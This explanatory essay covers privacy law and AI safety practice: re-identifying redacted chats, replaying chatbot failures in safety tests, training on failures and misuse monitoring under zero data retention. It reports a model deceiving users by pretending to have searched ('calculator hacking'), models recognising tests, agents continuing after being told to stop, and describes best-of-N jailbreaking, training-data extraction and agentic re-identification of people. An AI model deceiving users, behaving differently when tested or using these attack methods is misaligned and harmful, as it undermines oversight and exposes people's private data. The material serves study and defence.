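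Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people, so they knew whom each one described. They tested 15 model set-ups, and the best five each identified 47–48% of the people. Without web search, three models still named 15–28% from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then used Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, to mask the names in 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already identified. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a date range.

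More thorough rewriting protects people better but loses more information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this loss on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose subjects a search agent had identified or narrowed down to a few people. Their method, AURA, uses a model with web search to find details that could identify each interviewee, then replaces those passages with vaguer ones. They then counted how many pairs, each linking a fact about the interviewee to a point from the interview, a reader could still recover.

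| Treatment | Still identifiable, of 53 (range over three attacking models) | Pairings still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| An earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

Incident records differ from these interviews, in which people talked at length about their careers and often had published work that could be matched to what they said. The mother's kidney disease is probably not mentioned anywhere on the web, so a stranger with a search engine would have little to go on in the warfarin chat, although a neighbour might recognise the family at once. A programmer's or scientist's conversations with a chatbot are much more like the interviews. The four studies are also not fully independent, since Tianshi Li co-wrote three of them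 and all four draw on Anthropic's interviews in some way.

Even so, the results affect the legal test. Recital 26 takes account of cost and time, and a few dollars and a few minutes are not much of an obstacle. The university lab may be able to identify people even without the pharmacy's list. However, when Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is probably an undercount, but it suggests that today's methods fail on many redacted texts. A company cannot identify its vulnerable records by counting masked names. It would have to run such an attack on its own records before releasing them, and repeat it as models improve.

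### What the analyst loses

Suppose another customer of the Belgian pharmacy, Pieter, mentions that he is 38 and asks about his son Noah, who is 4 and has a fever. Noah had 240 mg of paracetamol at noon, and Pieter wants to know how much Noah can have at four o'clock. The chatbot mistakes the father's age for the patient's and answers that up to 1,000 mg is fine. That is a normal adult dose and about four times what a child of Noah's age should get.

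An analyst can find this error only by seeing both ages and knowing whose they are. Common methods of hiding personal details differ in how much of this information they keep.

| Version | What the analyst reads | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Someone asks about paracetamol for someone else; the chatbot allows 1,000 mg | No, the answer looks like ordinary adult advice |
| Broad generalisation | An adult asks about a child under 18 who had a dose earlier that day | Not reliably, since a 17-year-old may take 1,000 mg |
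| Narrow generalisation | A father in his thirties asks about a son aged 4 or 5 who had a child's dose four hours earlier | Yes |
| Consistent substitution | Tom, 41, asks about his son Finn, 5, who had 240 mg at one o'clock and wants more at five | Yes, although the names, ages and times are false |

**Deletion** is the easiest method to automate, but it destroys the most information in this case. The redacted chat doesn't look like a failure, so an analyst searching for dangerous answers would miss it.

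**Generalisation** replaces an exact value with a range. It works if the range matches the boundaries that matter for the failure, here the age bands for paracetamol. A privacy team without medical knowledge might well choose "under 18" because it covers more people and so reveals less.

**Consistent substitution** gives each person the same stand-in throughout, such as a false name or a numbered placeholder like "Person 1". Without the numbering, different people can end up with the same label. In the sample email that OpenAI uses to demonstrate Privacy Filter, the sender and the recipient both become "private person". That does little harm in a short email, but if Pieter had also asked about Noah's twelve-year-old sister by name, the analyst might no longer be able to tell which child had taken which dose. Times need the same consistency. Moving them all by one hour preserves the four-hour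 gap between doses.

Consistency weakens privacy because it lets a reader gather everything the chat contains about one person. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, which cut the average success rate of the attacks from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models still identified the person, treating the contradictions as transcription errors. The false values could more easily mislead an honest analyst. For example, changing a son's age to fourteen would be plausible, but it would make the chatbot's answer look far less dangerous.

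The AURA experiment suggests that this problem is general. Some versions hid a fixed list of eight attributes, including age, occupation and relationship status. From these, Li and colleagues could still recover 95–97% of the points people had made in their interviews, but only 72–75% of the facts about the people. A researcher studying attitudes to AI might accept that loss, but it is a serious problem for an analyst of chatbot failures, because the right answer to a medical question depends on facts about the patient.

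Software that redacts every chat on arrival removes details before anyone knows that something went wrong. The pharmacy would do better to let a few investigators read the complete chat, establish that the two ages caused the error, and then generalise or replace everything else before sharing the chat. Until they finish, the pharmacy holds a full record of a child's illness and must meet all the GDPR duties that apply to it.

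## Can a real failure be replayed in a safety test?

While the pharmacy still holds the complete warfarin chat, its engineers can replay it to find the cause of the mistake or to test a fix before it reaches customers. But the original situation is hard to reproduce closely, and many of the gaps have nothing to do with privacy.

### What the engineers have to rebuild

Ezell and colleagues call for a record of each tool's state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after its use, in addition to the complete inputs and the original model and settings.

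| Needed for the replay | Personal data? | How it gets lost for technical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, in order | Almost always | The software trims long chats and saves only the customer's view, not what reached the model |
| System prompt | Rarely | The pharmacy edits it and keeps no old versions |
| Model version | No | The AI company retires the model or updates it under the same name |
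| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) | No | Nobody logs them; even identical settings can give different text on busy servers |
| Retrieved documents | Sometimes | The leaflet's web page has changed |
| State of tools and accounts | Often | The order database shows only the current status, and the parcel has since arrived |

Deletion timers and redaction mostly affect the conversation, the retrieved documents and the account data. The rest of what a replay needs is usually missing because nobody saved it. Even a full log can have gaps. Ezell and colleagues note that a browser agent's snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

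Tools also make replay risky. If the pharmacy's chatbot could cancel orders, a replay connected to the live system might cancel a real one.

### When the failure does not come back

Suppose the engineers rebuild the chat, run it once, and get the right answer. The repair may have worked. But the rebuilt chat may lack whatever caused the mistake, or the mistake may be so rare that a single run would seldom show it. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

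1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 0.3%, about 1,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If redaction removes a detail that made the mistake more likely, and the rate drops to 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 runs for the same chance. If they stop at 1,000, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failure even if their repair did nothing, and they may credit the repair for a drop that the redaction caused.

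Engineers can check whether a rebuilt chat has kept the cause of the failure by replaying it on the old model as well. If the old model still fails at roughly the expected rate, the cause is still there, and a clean result from the new model is evidence that the repair worked. A clean result is little evidence of this if the old model never fails either. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.3% from one of 0.1% takes more runs than seeing a single failure. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers would need about 7,800 runs of each version.

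All those answers also have to be judged, and an automated grader makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, 1,000 runs will produce about five false alarms alongside three real failures.

### OpenAI's tests on real traffic

In December 2025, Marcus Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI described "production evaluations", which test a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. The method removes the last reply from a chat and has the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used the method to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release.

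They drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account identifiers and identifying details. For each sampled chat, they kept everything up to one of the user's messages and generated a single new reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader measured the real rates of misbehaviour. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the launch and revised them afterwards, before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

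OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast from replays was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means predicting 15 or about 7. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model worked about as well overall as the replays, since many rates barely moved.

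The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the old-model check on a large scale. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of de-identification, because GPT-5.4 answered the original text in production and received the cleaned text in the replay.

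These tests estimate how often a model fails across many users. Because they generate only one new reply per conversation, they would reveal almost nothing about whether the chatbot would repeat its warfarin advice. They also miss rare but serious failures. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

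To replay agent sessions, the researchers needed a substitute for live tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. With no extra help, its imitations fooled an automated judge 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They had chosen sessions for which the full state of the code survived. A pharmacy whose order database keeps changing may not have comparable sessions to choose from.

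### Why use real conversations at all?

Testers tend to write prompts for failures they have already imagined. A random sample of real chats can include cases they didn't think of, such as a conversation about a late parcel that turns into a question about warfarin. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed chats would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is only modest evidence that the method catches new problems, because it is one fairly common failure found in retrospect.

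Tests that replay real chats are harder for a model to recognise than conventional tests. This matters because a model that detects a test may not behave as it would with customers. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real chats, 5.1% of replayed chats and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests.

A safety test may be less convincing if it replays a chat from another company's model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that models' estimates of whether a transcript was a test depended on which family of models had written it. Regenerating up to nine of the most recent messages did not remove the difference. The experiment used only about 30 conversations from each source model, but it supports using real transcripts from the same family as the model being tested where possible, as OpenAI did in its ChatGPT replays.

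Outsiders rarely have that option, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. With 100,000 chats, they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for failures tied to agents than for other failures, so it would be a poor substitute for the pharmacy's logs if the failure involved the order system.

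### Is testing compatible with the original purpose?

The daughter wrote to the pharmacy for help with a parcel, and a replay would use her words to test software. If the pharmacy had told customers from the start that it also collected chats for testing, testing would be one of the original purposes. Testing would still need a legal basis, but not the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. Otherwise, that test normally applies.

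The closest precedent is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failure in 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It kept the copy for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker got in and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi about €248,000 for not deleting the copy as soon as it had fixed the fault.

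According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, the Court held that purpose limitation does not forbid such a test database if the testing is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that Digi's testing was linked to that reason because the company needed working access to subscriber data to perform its contracts, and correcting errors helped it do so.

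Suppose the pharmacy wants to replay the warfarin chat on the next version of its chatbot, in an isolated system. One of the five factors in Article 6(4) is the *link between the purposes*, which is close here because the test concerns the same service and the same mistake. The link would be weaker if the pharmacy put the chat into a general benchmark for medical chatbots.

The *context* includes what people could reasonably expect. A customer who received dangerous advice would probably expect the pharmacy to investigate it. Her mother never used the chatbot, so she had no reason to expect an investigation. The *nature of the data* also counts against the pharmacy because the chat describes an illness.

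The *consequences* for the family should be slight if few people see the chat and the replay cannot affect real orders, although a leak like Digi's would be serious. The pharmacy's *safeguards* can include replacing the names, restricting access and setting a deletion date. Removing the medical details would spoil the test, so the pharmacy has to rely more on controlling who sees them.

On balance, this replay would probably pass the compatibility test, but its health data would still need a separate exception under Article 9. A permanent collection of old failures is harder to defend, because engineers like to rerun it on every new model and so never reach the point at which Digi should have deleted its copy. The pharmacy could argue that it needs the chats for as long as it runs the chatbot, but it would have to review each chat regularly and explain why an artificial version would not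 work.

### Does safety testing count as scientific research?

If the replay counts as scientific research, the pharmacy can skip the compatibility test. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller adopts the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The pharmacy may also keep the data for longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, lists six factors for deciding whether work is scientific research: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable and shared results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. Work that meets all six is presumed to be scientific research, while a company whose work meets only some has to justify calling it that.

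Safety tests arguably count as research, since Recital 159 extends the term to technological development and privately funded work. In an EDPB example close to AI safety, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI, with ethical review and a peer-reviewed publication. The project counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. The study by Williams and colleagues has several of the same features. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published their method, including results that went against it.

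The argument against treating safety testing as research is that most of it serves a decision about a product. Engineers check whether a model is ready to launch, managers set the question, and the results often stay inside the company. The EDPB does not count a retailer's analysis of customer data for its own marketing as research, partly because the retailer shares nothing and its analysts are not independent. A safety test has a better aim than a marketing study, but that satisfies only one of the six factors.

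The research category probably covers studies but not routine checks. A project designed to answer a general question, with freedom to publish an unwelcome answer, has a good claim to be research. Replaying one chat to confirm a bug fix does not, though it may still pass the ordinary compatibility test. Even if the pharmacy's work counted as research, it would have to meet the other requirements, and the EDPB allows directly identifying data only where they are strictly necessary.

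The legal boundary of what counts as research may change. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR for the first time. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (November 2026), Science Europe asks legislators to define research by its methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation, and to include exploratory and reproducibility research. That wording would help a well-designed replay study more than a launch check.

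### Consumer chats and business customers' chats

OpenAI's ChatGPT study used only chats from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and everything sent through the API. OpenAI is the controller for consumer chats, meaning it decides the purposes for which the data is used. It can describe testing in its privacy policy, give users a setting to control it and take responsibility for the result.

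The pharmacy sends its chats to the AI company through an API, and the company handles them only as a processor, bound by the pharmacy's instructions. If the contract limits the company to generating replies, it is not allowed to replay the warfarin chat to test its next model. This is true even if the replay would pass the compatibility test, because the company would be breaking its instructions by choosing a purpose of its own. Under zero data retention, the company would usually have no chat to replay.

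The pharmacy can authorise a particular replay in writing, or run one itself from its own logs and send the AI company only the failure rate. But neither side has everything a faithful replay needs, because the pharmacy holds the order history and the system prompt, while the AI company controls the old model version and the filters around it. They may therefore need a contract that lets them work on the incident together.

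Without such contracts, developers test mainly on the traffic they are allowed to use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the filtered ChatGPT use they studied. Their agent tests relied on OpenAI's own programmers, whose work has little in common with a pharmacy's customer service. Failures in business software, where a chatbot can look up or change a patient's order, are among the least likely to appear in these replays.

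## May developers train models on real failures?

European law sometimes allows developers to train on personal data without consent, depending on what they train and what the failed conversation contains. Unlike replaying a conversation, training on it changes the model, and one customer's chat is hard to remove from a trained model.

### Three uses of a failed conversation

**Training a classifier** on the warfarin chat could help catch similar failures. A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads a chat and returns a score, such as the probability that the chat contains dosing advice a pharmacist should check. Developers give it labelled examples and adjust it until its scores match the labels. The most useful examples are real failures that the current classifier missed, because testers rarely think of them.

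A classifier also needs harmless chats, or it will raise too many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 chats a day, one of which is a serious failure, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Pharmacists would have to check about 100 false alarms a day to find at most one real failure. An error rate of 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about ten a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, the developers would need to run the classifier on about 30,000 harmless chats without a false alarm. They would therefore be using the chats of thousands of people for whom nothing went wrong, in a project that began with one bad answer.

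**Fine-tuning** continues the training of the main model on a small, chosen set of examples. A developer can pair the forty messages with the answer the chatbot should have given, or show the model a good and a bad answer side by side. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the good answer more likely. A real failure provides the bad answer and the exact circumstances that led to it. But one chat is not enough, because a model trained on it repeatedly may learn to recite it without giving safer answers about blood thinners. The developer would want several hundred cases with different drugs, illnesses and phrasings.

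**Labelling** means people read the chats and judge the answers. Both kinds of training depend on these judgements. A pharmacist would immediately see the mistake in the two-tablet answer, but an automated grader built on the same model as the chatbot might also rate it harmless.

The risks to the family differ too. A fine-tuned chatbot might repeat the daughter's words to later customers, while a classifier returns only a score and has no direct way to repeat them. Labelling means that a stranger reads about the mother's illness, but it leaves nothing in a model unless training follows.

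### The legitimate-interest test

Consent is rarely practical for this work, since the pharmacy has no contact with the mother and a user who agrees can later withdraw consent. Developers mostly rely on legitimate interests instead. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, explains how the three-step test for legitimate interests applies to AI models.

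Suppose the pharmacy wants to train a classifier that passes risky dosing questions to a pharmacist. It would use 400 of its own chats that contain bad answers and 30,000 harmless ones. The health data in these chats raise a separate problem to address after the test.

The first step is to check whether the pharmacy has a *lawful aim*. The EDPB wants the interest to be clearly stated and real, not speculative. Stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice easily meets that standard, particularly after a customer's mother has ended up in hospital. "Improving our AI" might be too vague. The EDPB's examples of possible legitimate interests include building a chatbot to help users and using AI to improve cybersecurity.

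*Necessity* is harder to show. The training has to serve the aim, and there must be no less intrusive method that would serve it equally well. To check this, the pharmacy could train one version of the classifier on artificial chats and another on real ones, then test both on real failures kept out of the training. If the two versions caught about the same number, the pharmacy would struggle to justify training on real chats. It should also cut each chat down to the relevant messages, because the classifier doesn't need details such as the delivery address.

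In the *balancing* step, the pharmacy weighs its aim against the effects on the people in the chats. The benefit to other patients is substantial, and the classifier is unlikely to reveal anything. Much depends on what customers could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the pharmacy and the kind of service it offers. According to the EDPB, a notice in a privacy policy is not enough on its own to prove such an expectation. Safeguards can also change the outcome. For example, the pharmacy might mask names, let customers opt out without giving a reason, and wait some weeks between collecting chats and training on them to give people time to object. The EDPB counts a safeguard as mitigation only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires.

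The classifier would probably pass this test. Fine-tuning the main model has the same aim but is harder to justify, because the model could repeat private text in an answer to somebody else. Sending all 30,400 chats to an outside labelling firm would be even harder to justify, because a few of the pharmacy's own staff could label the 400 failures and a sample of the rest. The AI company that supplies the model could not rely on the test to use the pharmacy's chats for its own purposes, because it holds them only as a processor.

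In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. But unlike people who post publicly, someone asking a pharmacy about her mother's kidneys does not expect strangers to read what she writes. In February 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports, the EDPB and the EDPS again took the view that legitimate interests can support AI training, in a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus. They also asked for more clarity on how companies should carry out the assessment, handle objections and inform people.

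### Health data and the bias exception

Article 9's ban on using health data still applies even if all three steps are passed, and Opinion 28/2024 does not examine that ban. The pharmacy also cannot treat a chat as ordinary data just because most of it concerns a parcel. In a 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole set of data collected together if the set contains even one sensitive item and the collector cannot separate the items when collecting them.

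The pharmacy could filter health details out of many of the harmless chats, but all 400 failures are about medicines. Customers who asked about their own tablets could give explicit consent. For the warfarin chat, the pharmacy would need the mother's consent too. Otherwise it would have to find another exception, make the record truly anonymous or write an artificial version.

The AI Act's original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not do. The 2026 amendments widened this permission in a new Article 4a. According to the think-tank report *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (CERRE, 2026), it now covers all AI systems and is no longer limited to providers. The use must still be strictly necessary.

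The permission therefore covers the pharmacy's chatbot, but only for correcting bias, not errors in general. If the pharmacy found that its chatbot gave dangerous answers twice as often to patients with kidney disease as to everyone else, it could argue that it needed health data to measure and remove the difference. If the chatbot gave the same bad warfarin advice to every patient, there would be no difference to remove, and Article 4a would not help.

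### What users can refuse

Companies' own terms add further limits. Anthropic trains on chats from its consumer plans only while the user's "model improvement" setting is on. Turning it off stops future training on both old and new chats. Anthropic does not train on Incognito chats even when the setting is on.

The refusal does not cover chats flagged for safety review. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, written when users had to opt in to ordinary training, already contained this exception. Anthropic separated a flagged chat from the user's ID and could then use it to train safety classifiers and "internal generative models". Anthropic could link the chat to the user again to enforce its rules.

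The exception makes sense because people who misuse a chatbot on purpose can also opt out of training. If Anthropic honored their refusal, the classifier would learn mostly from offenders who hadn't thought to opt out. But automated flags are sometimes wrong, so a nurse who asks about fatal overdoses may have her conversation used despite her refusal. In the EU, she could still object under Article 21 of the GDPR if Anthropic relied on legitimate interests, and Anthropic would then have to show compelling grounds to continue.

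Under its terms, OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations by default, though users can switch this off or use Temporary Chat. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI trains on data from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API only if the customer opts in.

Opting out of training also does not settle who may read a chat. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) summarised an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real chats and rate the replies, in a programme called Project Lily. OpenAI said that its Privacy Filter first removed personal information. The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of ChatGPT's "memories" of the user, which sometimes showed what the person had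 used ChatGPT for and where they might live.

Such a summary could help a labeller judge whether an answer suited the user. It also gathers details from separate conversations in one place, and researchers have used such details to identify people in redacted interviews. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats. OpenAI did not reply before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that, under the SRB judgment, it would not matter that a contractor could not tell who had written a prompt. A regulator would have to decide whether a help page is enough. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who have switched its setting on, after removing account identifiers.

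### Erasing a chat from a trained model

Suppose the AI company had lawfully fine-tuned its main model on the warfarin chat, and the daughter then asked for erasure. The company could delete its training copy in seconds, but it could not delete the chat from the model the same way, because training spreads each chat's influence over billions of weights that also reflect the rest of the training data.

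Most training text probably cannot be recovered word for word, but some can. Models are more likely to memorise a passage if it appeared many times in training, and larger models memorise more. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200.

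The dependable way to remove a chat from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is extremely expensive for text from the first stage of training, when a model learns from much of the web. Real failures usually enter later, during fine-tuning, so the company can restart from a copy of the model saved before that stage, though it would still have to redo and retest everything that came afterwards. A sensible company would collect erasure requests and apply them all to the next version.

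The developer also has to find the right chat. If it cut the link to the daughter's account to protect her privacy, it may no longer be able to tell which training example was hers. Keeping a separate key that links examples to accounts would solve this, but the examples would then clearly remain personal data.

"Unlearning" methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text, with the aim of avoiding retraining. They can hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. An output filter has a similar weakness because it blocks the daughter's words but leaves the weights unchanged.

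The law requires any of this only if the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because they hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Opinion 28/2024 rejects such a general answer and says regulators should assess each model. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both of someone extracting the data from the model and of queries revealing the data, even by accident. As with a redacted chat, the assessment covers all means reasonably likely to be used.

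A classifier that returns one number has a fair chance of meeting this standard for anonymity. For a chatbot fine-tuned on 400 medical conversations, the company would need evidence that it had tried to extract the conversations from the model and failed. If a model does contain personal data, rights such as erasure can extend to it. If the training was unlawful, a regulator can order the company to retrain or delete the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, although the company can still be punished for how it trained the model.

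An objection is therefore most effective before training starts. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data are in a trained model. That description is fair for most companies, but too pessimistic for one that fine-tunes in separate stages and keeps earlier versions of its model.

### The Omnibus rule on AI training

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have written the use of legitimate interests for AI into the GDPR as a new Article 88c. The EDPB and the EDPS thought this unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allowed it. Member states opposed the clause in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), and by June only a passage in the preamble was left. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026)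 that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI.

The Irish presidency of the Council revived the clause in September as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the member states made it part of their negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Germany objected mainly over other matters, and had pressed for looser rules on AI. noyb's *KI* (2026) describes a German proposal to restrict people's rights to get information from AI companies and to have their data corrected or erased.

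The European Parliament is divided and has yet to settle its position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments in early October. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

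Under the Council's version, developers could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. KIberblick reports that the balancing test remains, and that safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever legal basis a company chose. The preamble to the June draft, Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), called for "appropriate organisational, technical measures and safeguards". Its one example was protection against "non-disclosure of residually retained data", which presumably should read "disclosure". IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* explains that the Commission's version would have given people an unconditional right to object. The Council instead uses Article 21, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if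 it has compelling grounds.

The privacy group noyb calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, even for people who were never their customers. It dismisses the safeguards because the articles the Council refers to would apply anyway. This objection is largely right where a company relies on legitimate interests. But the right to object in Article 21 does not normally cover processing based on a contract, so if KIberblick's reading is correct, the Council would extend that right somewhat.

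Digital rights groups disagree about how acceptable the underlying idea is. EDRi (2026), a European network of such groups, accepts legitimate interests as a basis when companies apply the three steps properly, but fears that a special clause would create a presumption that large-scale reuse is legal. Supporters reply that the clause confirms an existing possibility and ends costly uncertainty. In September, when the current draft still lacked the clause, business groups complained in IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) that small European developers faced "lengthy, costly, and uncertain assessments".

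These two replies are hard to reconcile. Most of the paperwork stays if companies must still show necessity and balance the interests in each case, but EDRi's fear of a presumption has some basis if the clause spares them much of that work. The clause's effect would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the balancing test once a statute mentions AI by name.

Training on failures is one of the uses that need the clause least. Preventing dangerous answers is already a strong interest under Opinion 28/2024. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission also suggested that the balance may more easily favour training that benefits society, for example by improving security. A developer that wanted to train a phishing detector on its own consumer chats would still gain some certainty about its legal basis from the clause. It would also benefit from the Council's conditional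 right to object, because an unconditional right would let phishers withdraw their chats.

The Omnibus would change very little for the pharmacy. It would add a narrow exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training by accident, and the company would have to remove the data once it found them. If removing them meant rebuilding the model, the June draft would let the company keep them there as long as it prevented them from reaching outputs or third parties. The exception would not cover the mother's kidney disease, which is in the training set on purpose because it makes the advice dangerous. The draft also excluded sensitive data that people give to an AI system in use, and every real failure in a medical chatbot begins with something a user typed. IVSZ objected in September that operators cannot control what users type.

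## Can a provider watch for misuse without keeping its customers' data?

Developers often cannot look back at the business chats they are not allowed to train on, because the customer has bought zero data retention (ZDR). In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether they could offer ZDR on their most capable models and still catch misuse. By November they had arrived at similar designs, in which the customer stores the text, software searches it, and the provider's staff do not read it.

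### What zero data retention leaves out

Under ZDR, the provider's software screens each request for misuse while the model is answering it, then discards the text. Features that need stored data cannot work that way. OpenAI's Conversations and Files services store data even for customers with ZDR. When a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI holds the response for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and its ZDR terms do not cover beta products unless the contract includes them.

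Another exception covers suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for it and keeps any image the scan flags for a person to review, whatever retention terms the customer has. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the screening software assesses each request without any record of earlier ones, and this limitation started the dispute.

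### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models, then Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers with ZDR who wanted to use them had to accept 30 days of retention, whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Other models kept their existing terms, and nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Anthropic's safety roadmap records an internal report on retention in March and a decision by early May to change the practice for certain future models.

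Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the reason, which is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

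1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

Software that checks the 300 variations one at a time usually blocks each as an isolated bad request, but detecting the campaign requires checking them together.

In other cases, no single request looks bad. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem, because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. Agents can also misbehave without any attacker. If an agent carries on after a user tells it to stop, its next step may look like ordinary work to software that has no record of the instruction.

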